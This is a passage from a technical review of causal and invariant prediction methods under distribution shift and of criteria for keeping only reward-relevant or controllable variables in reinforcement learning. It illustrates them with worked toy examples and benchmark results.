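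The average error may matter more than the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a feature that is an effect of the target, where the strength of the effect is drawn anew for each environment. If the strengths average zero, a predictor that leaves this feature out has an average error in new environments no larger than that of a predictor that pools the training data and uses every feature. If the average is not zero, leaving the feature out is guaranteed to reduce the average error only if the strengths vary enough between environments.

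### Anchor regression, a setting between the two

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method for learners who expect changes of limited size. It needs an anchor, which is a variable that records where the training data differ, such as the hospital or the experimental batch that each case came from. Nothing else in the model influences the anchor. The method splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor can predict and a remainder, and minimises

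(mean squared remainder) + γ × (mean squared part that the anchor predicts).

If a model's predictions are too low in one hospital and too high in another, the second term is large. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary regression. Raising γ increases the penalty on errors that differ between hospitals. As γ goes to infinity, the method's coefficients converge to the causal ones if the anchor affects the target only through the features.

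Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear models, this sum equals the worst-case error over shifts up to a size set by γ. The learner can therefore choose γ based on the largest shift it needs to withstand.

In one of their examples, the anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal chance and a hidden variable H affects both the feature and the target:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

X and Y could be the activities of two genes, and H the activity of an unobserved gene that regulates both. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. Ordinary regression gives 1.67 because X tends to be high when H is high. The hidden common cause is again the problem, and regressing on the causal parent alone does not fix it.

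Now replace A with a fixed shift in X. Working through the equations gives these mean squared errors:

| Shift in X | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

The causal coefficient has the same error at every shift. Ordinary regression has a lower error than the causal coefficient when the shift is below 2, and anchor regression does when the shift is below about 3.5. With γ = 5, anchor regression has the smallest possible worst-case error for shifts up to 2.24.

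Anchor regression protects only against the kinds of shift that the anchor produced in training. If the training data come from several hospitals, it gives no protection against a change unlike any difference between those hospitals. However, when Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden variable H instead of X, the causal coefficient does worse than both ordinary and anchor regression at every size of shift. Ordinary and anchor regression use X partly as a clue to H, which helps when H shifts.

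### Finding the causes by looking for what stays the same

These guarantees are of little use to a learner that doesn't know which features are causes. Peters and colleagues reason that if the causal parents predict in the same way everywhere, a learner can find them by searching for features that do so. Their method, invariant causal prediction, requires data from several environments but no knowledge of what caused the differences between them.

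For each subset of the features, the method tests whether regressing the target on that subset gives the same coefficients and the same spread of errors in every environment. It then reports only the features that all the passing subsets share. If the passing subsets are {water}, {water, age} and {water, fever}, it reports water, because every subset that fits the data includes it.

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, the set of true parents passes with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever it passes, all the reported features belong to it, so the method rarely reports a false cause, though it can miss true ones.

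Peters and colleagues apply the idea to data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the knockout data than in the undisturbed data. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

The drawback is that the method is conservative. With only one environment, the empty set passes, so the method reports no causes. More varied environments let it report more. It also has to test every subset of features, which means 1,048,576 tests for 20 features.

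Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that this caution makes the method poorly suited to prediction. When all the environments are identical, it uses no features, even though using all of them, as their own method would, appears safe.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Images pose a further problem, because their features are pixels, and pixels don't cause the animal in a photograph to be a cow. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a neural network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in beige deserts. The network learns to rely on the colour of the landscape, so it misclassifies a cow on a beach. If cows appear on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% from another, the difference is evidence that the landscape is a spurious feature.

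Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data and minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a condition. The learner must find a representation Φ for which a single predictor w, placed on top of it, is the best possible in every training environment. Writing Rᵉ for the error in environment e, the objective is to

minimise the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the environments, with w minimising Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in each of them.

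This is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues also give a practical version, IRMv1. It treats Φ as the whole predictor and adds a penalty for each environment where multiplying every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error.

The regression above shows how the penalty works. Let s be 1 in one environment and 0.8 in another, and let the learner predict a·x + b·r. The penalty vanishes only if

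a(1 − a) + b(s − b) = 0

for both values of s. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.2b = 0, so r must have no weight. Then a is either 1, which is the causal predictor, or 0, which ignores both features and predicts badly. Two environments that differ only a little are enough to identify the causal feature, provided that the learner has enough data to measure the difference.

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated the method on coloured images of handwritten digits. The learner had to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), and a random 25% of the labels were made wrong. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A learner that uses only shape can be right 75% of the time in every environment, while one that uses only colour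 is right 85% of the time on average in training but 10% of the time in the test.

ERM relied mainly on the colour and scored below chance in the test. IRM did worse than ERM in training but better in the test. The demonstration made IRM famous, but later results were less encouraging. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports test losses on coloured digits, where lower is better. On one version of the task, an ideal predictor had a loss of 0.58 and ERM had 1.44. Two implementations of IRMv1 avoided the misleading colour, but both had a loss of 0.69, which is what a learner gets by giving each answer a probability of one half.

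### Where invariant risk minimisation fails

With too few training environments, IRM can keep spurious features. Suppose there are two, r₁ and r₂, and y = x + s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + noise. In one training environment s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.5, and in the other the values are swapped. The prediction x + 0.75r₁ + 0.75r₂, which is also what ERM learns from the pooled data, has a penalty of zero in both environments. Its training error is 1.125, compared with 2.25 for x alone, so IRM selects it over x alone. If s₁ and s₂ both change to −1, its error rises to 7.125, while that of x alone is 3. A third training environment with s₁ = s₂ = 1 would have given this prediction a nonzero penalty.

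Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear problems, invariance across the training environments implies invariance everywhere if there are enough of those environments and they differ sufficiently. The number of environments must exceed d − r + d/r, where d is the number of dimensions in the problem and r is the number the representation keeps. With ten dimensions, a representation that keeps five needs more than 7 environments, and one that keeps a single dimension needs more than 19. In their experiments, two or three were often enough. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear problems, which include almost everything neural networks do.

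*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that IRM can fail badly when the learner is nonlinear. It constructs a predictor that matches the ideal invariant one on nearly all the training data and matches ERM on the rest, which is so small a share that the IRM penalty is close to zero. But in a new environment whose spurious features are far enough from those seen in training, the predictor matches ERM on almost every case. It then fails as ERM does, which IRM was meant to prevent.

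The practical version, IRMv1, has a separate weakness. Unlike the full objective, it tests only a constant multiplier, so a predictor can pass when a more flexible use of the same representation would differ between environments. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), IRMv1 can therefore miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and generalise worse than ERM. If the learner does find the right invariances, it may still choose a worse predictor than it could have, because the size of the loss varies between environments.

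*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader explanation of why methods of this type do not consistently beat ERM. It proves that a predictor will succeed if it is optimal in every training environment and those environments together cover every combination of causal and spurious factors. In the animal example, the training environments would have to include both cows and camels in both pastures and deserts. A learner with few environments cannot check whether it has such coverage. Requiring invariance may also make the learner discard information about the causes, as happens when it answers every question with one half.

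### Does a causal model adapt faster?

A learner that can train on examples from the new environment has less need of guarantees. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that with unlimited labelled data from that environment, no method beats learning from those data alone. Causal knowledge can therefore help only when such examples are scarce. They suggest keeping the old relation between the target and its invariant features and using the new examples to relearn how the other features relate to both, but they offer no guarantee for this method.

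In 2020 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made the stronger claim that the correct causal model adapts fastest of all candidate models. They proposed using speed of adaptation to discover which of two variables is the cause. The reasoning is the same as for the Austrian and Swiss weather stations, where the causal model had fewer parts to replace.

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, find that this reasoning is incomplete. They study a cause and an effect that can each take K values. After the distribution of the cause changes, the causal model has K parameters to update and the reversed model has K² + K (20 against 420 when K = 20). But standard bounds on the speed of learning depend on the squared distance between the old and new parameters, not on how many parameters have to change. Le Priol and colleagues prove that when the cause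 changes, this distance is at least K times as large for the reversed model. When the effect changes, either model can have the shorter distance.

An invented example with K = 2 shows how the advantage can switch from one model to the other. It rains on half of all days, and people carry umbrellas on 60% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones. The causal model stores the chance of rain and the chance of umbrellas given the weather. The reversed model stores the chance of umbrellas and the chance of rain given whether people carry umbrellas. For each stored probability, the squared distance is half the square of the change in its log-odds.

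| Change | Causal model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| It rains on 90% of days | 50% → 90%. Distance 2.4 | 50% → 58%, 60% → 93%, 40% → 86%. Distance 4.9 |
| People carry umbrellas on 90% of days, whatever the weather | 60% → 90%, 40% → 90%. Distance 5.0 | 50% → 90%, 60% → 50%, 40% → 50%. Distance 2.6 |

In the second case, the causal model stores a separate chance of an umbrella for each kind of weather, and must change every one to the same new value. With 20 kinds of weather, it must make 20 changes. The reversed model makes that large change only once, and must also remove the link between umbrellas and rain. The further the new behaviour is from the old, the more the repeated changes put the causal model at a disadvantage.

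Le Priol and colleagues tested the analysis with K = 20 on 100 randomly generated pairs of distributions. Both models began with a perfect fit to the old distribution and then learned from new samples one at a time. When the probabilities came from a uniform distribution, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the reversed model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it adapted faster on average when the two kinds of change were equally common.

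The causal model's advantage was less clear in other settings. When the researchers generated distributions in which a few outcomes had most of the probability, the causal model had only a slight lead after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent lead after changes to the effect. With normally distributed variables, the causal model again led slightly after changes to the cause, and the two models learned at the same speed after changes to the effect.

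## Proofs about keeping only controllable or reward-relevant variables

An agent that acts for reward can also keep only the variables that bear on its reward, or only those its actions can change. Researchers have defined both criteria exactly and proved when the resulting representation is enough for optimal behaviour. Most of the proofs assume that the environment stays as it was in training, so their implications for a changed environment depend on what each criterion discards.

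### Bisimulation

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. An agent can treat such states as one and lose nothing. Exact matches are rare, so in 2004 Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance:

d(s, t) = maximum over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

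Here r is the reward, P(· | s, a) is the distribution of next states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. W is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Since d appears on both sides, one starts with d = 0 everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances converge. The best achievable values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them.

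In the rat's box from the first section, pressing earns 9 points with the tone and −1 without it, and the next trial doesn't depend on this one. The distance between tone and silence is therefore 10. The lamp doesn't affect any reward, so the distance between lit and dark is 0. The same is true of the radio once it no longer follows the timer. Bisimulation therefore keeps the tone and drops the lamp and the radio.

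The second term in the formula makes the distance depend on future states. Suppose a click sounds in a random half of the trials, and the tone follows on the next trial with probability 0.9 after a click and 0.1 otherwise. The click doesn't change the immediate reward, but it shifts 0.8 of the next trial's probability between states that are 10 apart. With γ = 0.9, the distance between click and no click is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, so bisimulation keeps the click. The best policy is still to press during a tone, so bisimulation can keep information that the task doesn't require.

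Bisimulation can also keep too little information. Before the rat has found food, pressing seems to lose it 1 point and earn nothing in every situation, so all the distances are 0 and the rat merges tone with silence. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* that such a representation doesn't help with exploration when rewards are rare. A similar problem arises if the goal changes so that food depends on the lamp being lit, because a rat whose bisimulation was built for the old reward has no lamp in its representation.

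### Value equivalence

Bisimulation compares states, while value equivalence compares models. An agent that plans with a model of its environment repeats one calculation many times, the Bellman update:

(T v)(s) = expected value of [ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) define value equivalence for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions. Each function gives every state a number, usually a current estimate of how good the state is. A model is value equivalent to the environment if it gives the right Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. This update is the expected reward for the policy's action plus the expected discounted value that the function gives the next state. The model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect these updates.

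Adding policies or functions can only reduce the number of models that qualify. A simplified box without sounds illustrates how fast this number falls. The box has four states (feeder open or shut, with the lamp lit or dark) and three actions. For each of the 12 state-action pairs, a model needs the probabilities of the four possible next states. These sum to 1, so only three are free, and the model has 36 free numbers.

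| What the functions depend on | Free numbers left |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant) | 36 |
| Also whether the feeder is open | 24 |
| Also whether the lamp is lit | 12 |
| Also whether both happen together | 0 |

In the last row, only the true transition probabilities qualify. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that with |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the model has at most |S| × (|S||A| − mk) free parameters left. They also show that a model that is correct for |A| well-chosen policies is correct for all the others. In the box, "always press", "always pull" and "always rest" are enough.

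However, an agent comparing many policies doesn't need a perfect model if its goal never changes, as Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove in *Proper Value Equivalence*. They require only that the model gives each policy its correct long-run value. Many models usually meet this requirement even when it covers all policies, and planning with any of them yields an optimal policy. Such a model could have the radio play at any time, since the radio affects no policy's value. The guarantee does require correct values for every deterministic policy, because one left out might be the only optimal policy.

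New goals are more demanding than new policies. If P is a policy's matrix of transition probabilities and r lists the rewards of the states, the policy's values are

v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

A model that gives the right v for every possible r must have the right inverse matrix, and therefore the right P. If it does so for every policy, it has all the true transition probabilities. So an agent can ignore most of its environment if it has only one goal, less as the range of its future goals widens, and nothing if it must be ready for any goal. This is close to what Richens, Abel and colleagues concluded from the behaviour of agents that pursue many goals. As in their theorem, the model recovered is not a full causal model.

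A narrow criterion is most useful to an agent with limited memory. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model fitted to predict all transitions as well as possible can fail to be value equivalent even when another model of the same size would be. Such a model may use its capacity to predict the radio's programme and make errors about the feeder.

An agent can also learn what is relevant from a demonstrator instead of a reward. In *TransMASK*, Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026) train a robot to imitate a human expert and use the same training signal to learn which features of the scene to suppress. They assume that each feature is either wholly relevant or wholly irrelevant. The method depends on irrelevant features varying while the expert's action stays the same, so demonstrations in which tone and radio always coincide would not show which of them is relevant.

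### Inverse models

Criteria based on control don't need a reward. An inverse model infers which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. If the agent is walking past a pond, the ducks on the water don't help infer whether it stepped left or right, so a learner trained this way can leave them out.

An inverse model that compares only successive observations can also drop things the agent controls. For example, an agent might step left or right along a corridor of nine positions labeled A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C. A move from A to B, B to C or C to A is always a step right, and the reverse moves are always steps left. The labels are enough to infer every action, but an agent that knows only its current label cannot tell position 1 from positions 4 and 7.

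Looking further ahead solves this. An agent that goes from position 4 to position 7 in three steps must have moved right first, and one that goes from 4 to 1 must have moved left first. The learner therefore has to distinguish position 1 from position 7 to infer the first action.

Efroni and colleagues gave the first proof that a multi-step method of this kind discards exogenous noise. They assume that the state has an endogenous part s and an exogenous part e that evolve separately,

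P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(e′ | e),

and that each observation contains enough information to identify both. Their algorithm builds up sequences of actions one step at a time. At each stage it tries every sequence on its list and trains a classifier to guess, from the final observation, which sequence produced it. If the classifier can't tell two sequences apart, they lead to the same endogenous state, and the algorithm deletes one of them.

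The number of trials the method needs grows with the square of the number of endogenous states times the number of actions, and in proportion to episode length. It does not depend directly on the number of exogenous states, which can be very large. For example, twenty ducks that are each in or out of view have 1,048,576 arrangements, and some methods that learn to recognise real transitions create a separate state for each. The guarantee requires the endogenous part to be nearly deterministic and every episode to start from nearly the same endogenous state.

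Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, removed the need for a fixed starting point. Their method, AC-State, learns an encoder f that turns each observation x into one of a finite number of states. It minimises

−log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ); k),

averaged over horizons k from 1 up to a maximum K. Among the encoders that do this equally well, it chooses the one with the fewest states. The proof has two halves. Once the learner knows the endogenous states, the exogenous part adds nothing to its inference about the action, so the smallest encoder leaves it out. And any two distinct endogenous states lead to different inferences at some horizon, so the encoder must separate them.

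The first half holds only if the agent's behaviour during training does not depend on the exogenous part, as when it acts randomly. If a rat presses whenever the radio plays, the radio helps to infer that the rat pressed, so training can favour an encoder that keeps information about the radio. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many endogenous states, that transitions between them are deterministic, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes environments where a robot can break or get permanently stuck.

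### A correction to the horizon

The second half of the proof contained an error. Lamb and colleagues set the maximum horizon K to D, the largest number of steps in the shortest route between any two states. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, show that this horizon can be too short.

In one of their examples, the agent has a choice only at a junction a. Going left takes it through b and c and back to a, and going right takes it through d and back to a. No shortest route is longer than three steps, so D = 3. But four is the smallest number of steps after which an agent starting from a could be in either c or d. For shorter horizons, the number of steps alone determines which of the two states is possible, so the encoder can merge c and d without making the inverse model's predictions worse. Merging them is wrong because the agent's first turn at a can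 determine which of them it is in four steps later.

Levine and colleagues prove that if any finite horizon is enough, a horizon of 2D² + D is enough, which is 21 steps in this example. The bound can't be much improved, because in some environments the method fails at any horizon below roughly D²/2.

If both loops take three steps, no horizon is enough. Suppose left leads through b and c, and right through d and e. The agent can be at b only 1, 4, 7, … steps after leaving the junction, and at c only 2, 5, 8, … steps after, so the encoder never has to distinguish b from c. If it merges them, the agent cannot tell from the merged state whether its next step leads back to the junction.

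Their solution, ACDF, adds a forward model that predicts the next encoded state from the current one and the action. The next state is uncertain given the merged state, so the forward model makes errors until the encoder separates b from c. Levine and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a long enough horizon, any encoder that minimises the combined loss correctly represents the endogenous part.

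### The variable that an agent cannot move but must see

A correct representation of the endogenous part may still be the wrong representation for the task. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, study the inverse criterion in the form

I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ).

Z is the representation, and I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In one constructed environment, every action can still be inferred perfectly after two states are merged, but the agent needs to act differently in those states. With the merged representation, it earns half of the best possible return. Another example is a self-driving car, which does not control the colour of the stoplight, so its representation may omit the colour and the car may run the light.

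Whether the rat's tone is such a variable depends on a detail of the box. Suppose the rat chooses its actions at random, the lever springs back at once, and the rat sees only the feeder and the lamp afterwards. An open feeder means it pressed, and a lit lamp means it pulled. If neither happened, it either rested or pressed while the tone was off, so knowing whether the tone was on helps to tell which. This knowledge reduces the average uncertainty about the action from 0.46 to 0.33 bits, so the inverse model keeps the tone.

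If the lever instead stays down until the next trial, a lowered lever means the rat pressed, a lit lamp means it pulled, and neither means it rested. The rat can infer every action without the tone, so the smallest representation omits the tone. A rat using this representation presses on every trial and earns 4 points instead of 4.5.

Rakelly and colleagues prove that requiring the representation to also predict the current reward doesn't repair the criterion. Before the rat presses, tone and silence both bring no reward, so the representation can predict the reward at that moment without telling them apart. Bisimulation keeps the tone because it compares states by the reward each action would bring.

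The counterexample is consistent with the proofs of Efroni, Lamb and Levine. They assume that the exogenous part does not affect the endogenous part, and Lamb and colleagues guarantee optimal behaviour only if the reward does not depend on the exogenous part. They count an obstacle that blocks a robot's arm as endogenous. The tone breaks one of these conditions however we describe the box. If the feeder is part of the state, the tone affects it, and if the food is only a reward, that reward depends on the tone.

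Rakelly and colleagues also examine two criteria based on predicting the future. Under the first, the representation is trained to predict future states without knowing the action. It can drop things that the agent controls completely, such as a gripper that opens or closes at every step, because the present state gives no information about their future values. The second criterion, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ), includes the action, and they prove that it is sufficient for every reward function. However, it keeps everything predictable, so if the radio plays whole songs, the rat has to learn the songs. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no general representation can be sufficient for every policy and contain less information.

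### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has, regardless of what the outcomes are worth. In a state s, it is the greatest mutual information that the agent can create between its action A and the outcome S′:

E(s) = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) · P(s′ | s, a) · log₂ [ P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s) ]

The sum runs over all actions and outcomes, p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, and P(s′ | s) is the resulting overall probability of outcome s′ given s.

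If the lever springs back again, the possible outcomes are an open feeder, a lit lamp or neither. During the tone, the three actions lead to three different outcomes, so empowerment is log₂3 = 1.58 bits. In silence, pressing and resting have the same outcome, and empowerment falls to 1 bit. A rat that hears the tone therefore has 1.29 bits of empowerment on average. A rat that doesn't hear it sees the lever work half the time and has 1.17 bits. Learning about the tone therefore increases the rat's empowerment, even though the rat cannot change the tone.

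Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, arguing that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment and that seeking empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model. They tested the psychological side of the idea with children and adults, but acknowledge that nobody has yet formally connected the two theories.

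Some variables that matter for reward don't help a learner control its environment. In a video game that Rakelly and colleagues used, the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The fruit's position changes where the paddle should be but not how it moves, so knowing that position doesn't give the player more control over the paddle. Empowerment also gives useless control the same weight as useful control. If the rat had a hundred chains that each lit a different lamp, losing the feeder would reduce its empowerment during the tone by only about 0.01 bits.

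### Separating the controllable variables

The methods so far give the agent one label for its whole controllable state. If that label combines the feeder and the lamp, a change in the lamp's wiring may force the agent to relearn both. In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) try to recover the separate variables from images by comparing what happens after each action with what happens when the agent does nothing.

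Suppose the lamp is lit after 95% of pulls and comes on by itself in 1% of rests, while the radio plays half the time in either case. The scene "lamp lit, radio playing" is (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5) = 95 times as likely after a pull as after a rest. The radio's 0.5 cancels, so the ratio depends only on the lamp. The same comparison for pressing during a tone isolates the feeder.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that this identifies the true variables if each of them is affected by at least one action and the learned solution is sparse, meaning that each action's distinctive effect appears in at most one learned variable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that their training procedure favours sparse solutions. The theorem does not cover the tone, because no action affects it.

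### Combining control and reward

Denoised MDPs, the method by Wang and colleagues that underlies the two-by-two table in the first section, divide a learned world model into parts according to whether the agent can control them and whether they are relevant to the reward. Training penalises information in the part that the agent uses for control, which pushes as much as possible into the other parts. The radio can be moved out of the part used for control because it is irrelevant to the reward. An uncontrollable variable that affects the reward can be moved out only if it contributes a separate term to the reward, as the weather does in the curtain example. The tone has to stay because it determines the reward for a press, and the falling fruit in the paddle game has to stay too. The method therefore avoids the counterexample, but it still drops the lamp, which is irrelevant to the current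 reward.

Causal Dynamics Learning, which Zizhao Wang, Peter Stone and others proposed in 2022, keeps the controllable variables and whatever influences them. For each pair of variables, it tests whether the present value of one helps predict the next value of the other when the learner already knows everything else. It also tests whether the agent's action helps predict each variable's next value. If causes always come before their effects and the learner observes every variable, seven variables require only 7 × 8 = 56 tests, far fewer than the billion or so possible causal graphs.

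In the box, this method keeps the feeder, the lamp and the tone, and drops the radio. But the tests work only if the tone and the radio sometimes differ. If the radio always copies the tone exactly, neither sound adds information once the learner knows the other, so the method would drop both.

The table compares which variables each criterion keeps, assuming the rat has heard the tone and the radio separately. The last column gives the points per trial right after the lit lamp starts to earn the food.

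| Criterion | Tone | Lamp | Radio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation or value equivalence, for the food reward | Keeps | Drops | Drops | 0 |
| Multi-step inverse model, if the lever stays down | Drops | Keeps | Drops | 9 |
| Denoised MDP | Keeps | Drops | Drops | 0 |
| Causal Dynamics Learning | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | 9 |
| Predicting the next state from state and action | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps if predictable | 9 |

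Causal Dynamics Learning does well here because the new goal concerns something the rat controls. It would fail in the paddle game, where the fruit influences nothing that the player controls. It also saves less effort than its small final representation suggests, because, as Lamb and colleagues note, both this method and Denoised MDPs must learn about the exogenous variables before they can discard them. Causal Dynamics Learning must also be given a list of meaningful variables, which a camera does not provide.

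### Fewer states for larger problems

A small representation may also help an agent transfer what it has learned to a larger version of the same problem. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies agents that train from some starting states and are tested from others, possibly much further from the goal. The transition rules, rewards and observations stay the same.

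Bisimulation is of little use for generalizing to new states. In an endless corridor with food at one end, the value of a position depends on its distance from the food, so no two positions are bisimilar, and an agent that goes farther than before meets only new states. Mustakim and Lehnert weaken the criterion by weighting each mismatch by how often the agent visits the state. Two abstract states, "at the food" and "elsewhere", are then enough if the agent tolerates a small error. However, the abstraction now depends on the agent's policy. For a policy that always walks away from the food, the whole corridor could become one state.

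They prove that the agent's loss in the test is at most the sum of two errors. The approximation error comes from merging states that differ, and it falls as the number of abstract states, n, rises. The other error comes from differences between the abstract training and test problems, including abstract states that the agent meets in the test but did not learn about in training. After T training steps, the bound contains a term

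(n − 1) / (T + n − 1)

for such unfamiliar states. With T = 1,000, this is 0.9% for 10 abstract states and 50% for 1,000. The total bound is therefore lowest at an intermediate n.

A version of the children's game of hot and cold, played on an endless grid, illustrates the trade-off. After each move, the agent is told only whether it got closer to the goal, and it remembers its last few moves and their results. It trains within three steps of the goal but starts the test up to 50 steps away. Remembering four steps worked much better than remembering one or two. With longer memories, the agent made more mistakes because it kept meeting sequences that had never occurred in training.

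This U-shaped result rests on strong assumptions. The agent already has its abstraction, and its estimates are accurate for every abstract state it learned about. The frequencies with which it visits the abstract states in training and in the test are drawn at random, with every possible pattern equally likely. Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that a small, finite set of abstract states is necessary for this kind of generalisation. But their bound is only an upper limit on the loss, so its rise with n does not prove that an agent with many abstract states must do worse.

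The abstract states also have to be the right ones, and training has to cover them. In another of their examples, a sign at the start shows whether the agent should go left or right, and three abstract states (one for each sign and one for the goal) are enough at any distance. But an agent that saw only one of the signs in training would still fail when it saw the other.

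## Causal features against all features in prediction benchmarks

The proofs show that a learner that predicts from causes alone is protected against the worst changes but predicts less accurately than it could when changes are mild. They do not show which kind of change is common in real data. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, looked for an answer in 16 prediction tasks from health care, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Predictors that used every available feature did best in all 16, both in the training domain and in a new one. Those who replied to the paper mostly accept these results but dispute what they imply about causes.

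### How the comparison worked

Each task is a table of cases with a yes-or-no target, such as whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed or voted in a presidential election. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt published in 2023 for testing models under domain shifts. In the income task, for example, the training data come from other parts of the United States and the new domain is New England. The new domain is people without a high school diploma in the unemployment task, and people who are overweight or obese in the hypertension task.

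Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and a doctor's advice. They labelled a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and the reverse is hard to argue. Their arguably causal set contains these features, plus features that influence the target but may also respond to it, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain. They labelled a feature anti-causal if the target almost certainly influences it and the reverse is hard to argue.

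The diabetes task has 25 features. Four are causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. The arguably causal set adds another 13, for a total of 17. These 13 include obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking, which affect the risk of diabetes but also change after a diagnosis, because patients try to eat better and insulin therapy can add weight. Six are anti-causal, including high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance, which people have more reason to buy because treatment is expensive. The other two fit none of these groups.

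The strict causal sets are small. In the income task, the set contains only age, sex, race and place of birth, out of 23 features. Education and occupation are only arguably causal, because people also need income to pay for college and may choose their work based on the money they already have. Two of the hospital tasks have 7,491 features, of which five are causal.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained between 12 and 23 learning methods, including boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network, methods designed to withstand domain shifts, and causal methods such as IRM. The causal methods need at least two sufficiently large training domains, which eight of the tasks provide. The researchers ran each method 50 times with different settings and kept the settings that gave the best accuracy on held-out cases from the training domain. No model could learn from the new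 domain before the test. In total, they trained 42,000 models for the main comparison.

They recorded accuracy in both domains and the shift gap, which is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domain. They then compared the models from each feature set that had the best combinations of these scores. They used test results to select these models, but did so for every feature set.

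### What Nastl and Hardt found

Models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both domains, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the strict causal set in all 16. In seven tasks, models using only the causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

The shift gaps give little evidence that causal features make up for their lower accuracy with greater stability. In seven tasks, the gap was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features. Causal features had the smaller gap only in predicting hospital deaths, where the models using them predicted the same outcome for every patient. The gap with all features was not detectably different from the gap with arguably causal features in 15 of the 16 tasks.

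The advantage varied a lot. On diabetes, the best model beat a constant guess by only about one percentage point in the new domain, so this task is a weak test of any set of features. On income, that gap was about 20 points.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used the same groups of features on several of the same tasks, but averaged over five random settings for each learner instead of tuning it. The table gives average accuracy in the training domain, then in the new one.

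| Learner | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 81.2% → 69.9% | 84.8% → 76.7% | 85.2% → 77.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 80.5% → 69.7% | 81.9% → 73.8% | 83.6% → 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises error in the worst group) | 80.9% → 69.6% | 83.8% → 73.5% | 78.4% → 72.3% |
| IRM | 67.9% → 61.2% | 68.2% → 63.0% | 71.2% → 64.9% |
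| VREx (penalises differences in error between domains) | 54.4% → 56.6% | 62.3% → 63.5% | 59.7% → 63.1% |

With XGBoost, the most accurate learner, switching from the causal to the arguably causal features adds 6.8 points in the new domain, and including all the remaining features adds only another 0.3. Most of the loss from using only the causal features therefore comes from leaving out probable causes. For three of the five learners, the arguably causal features did slightly better in the new domain than the full set. A broad set of likely causes performs much closer to the full set than the main finding suggests, although it still offers no clear advantage.

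### Why effects of the target can help

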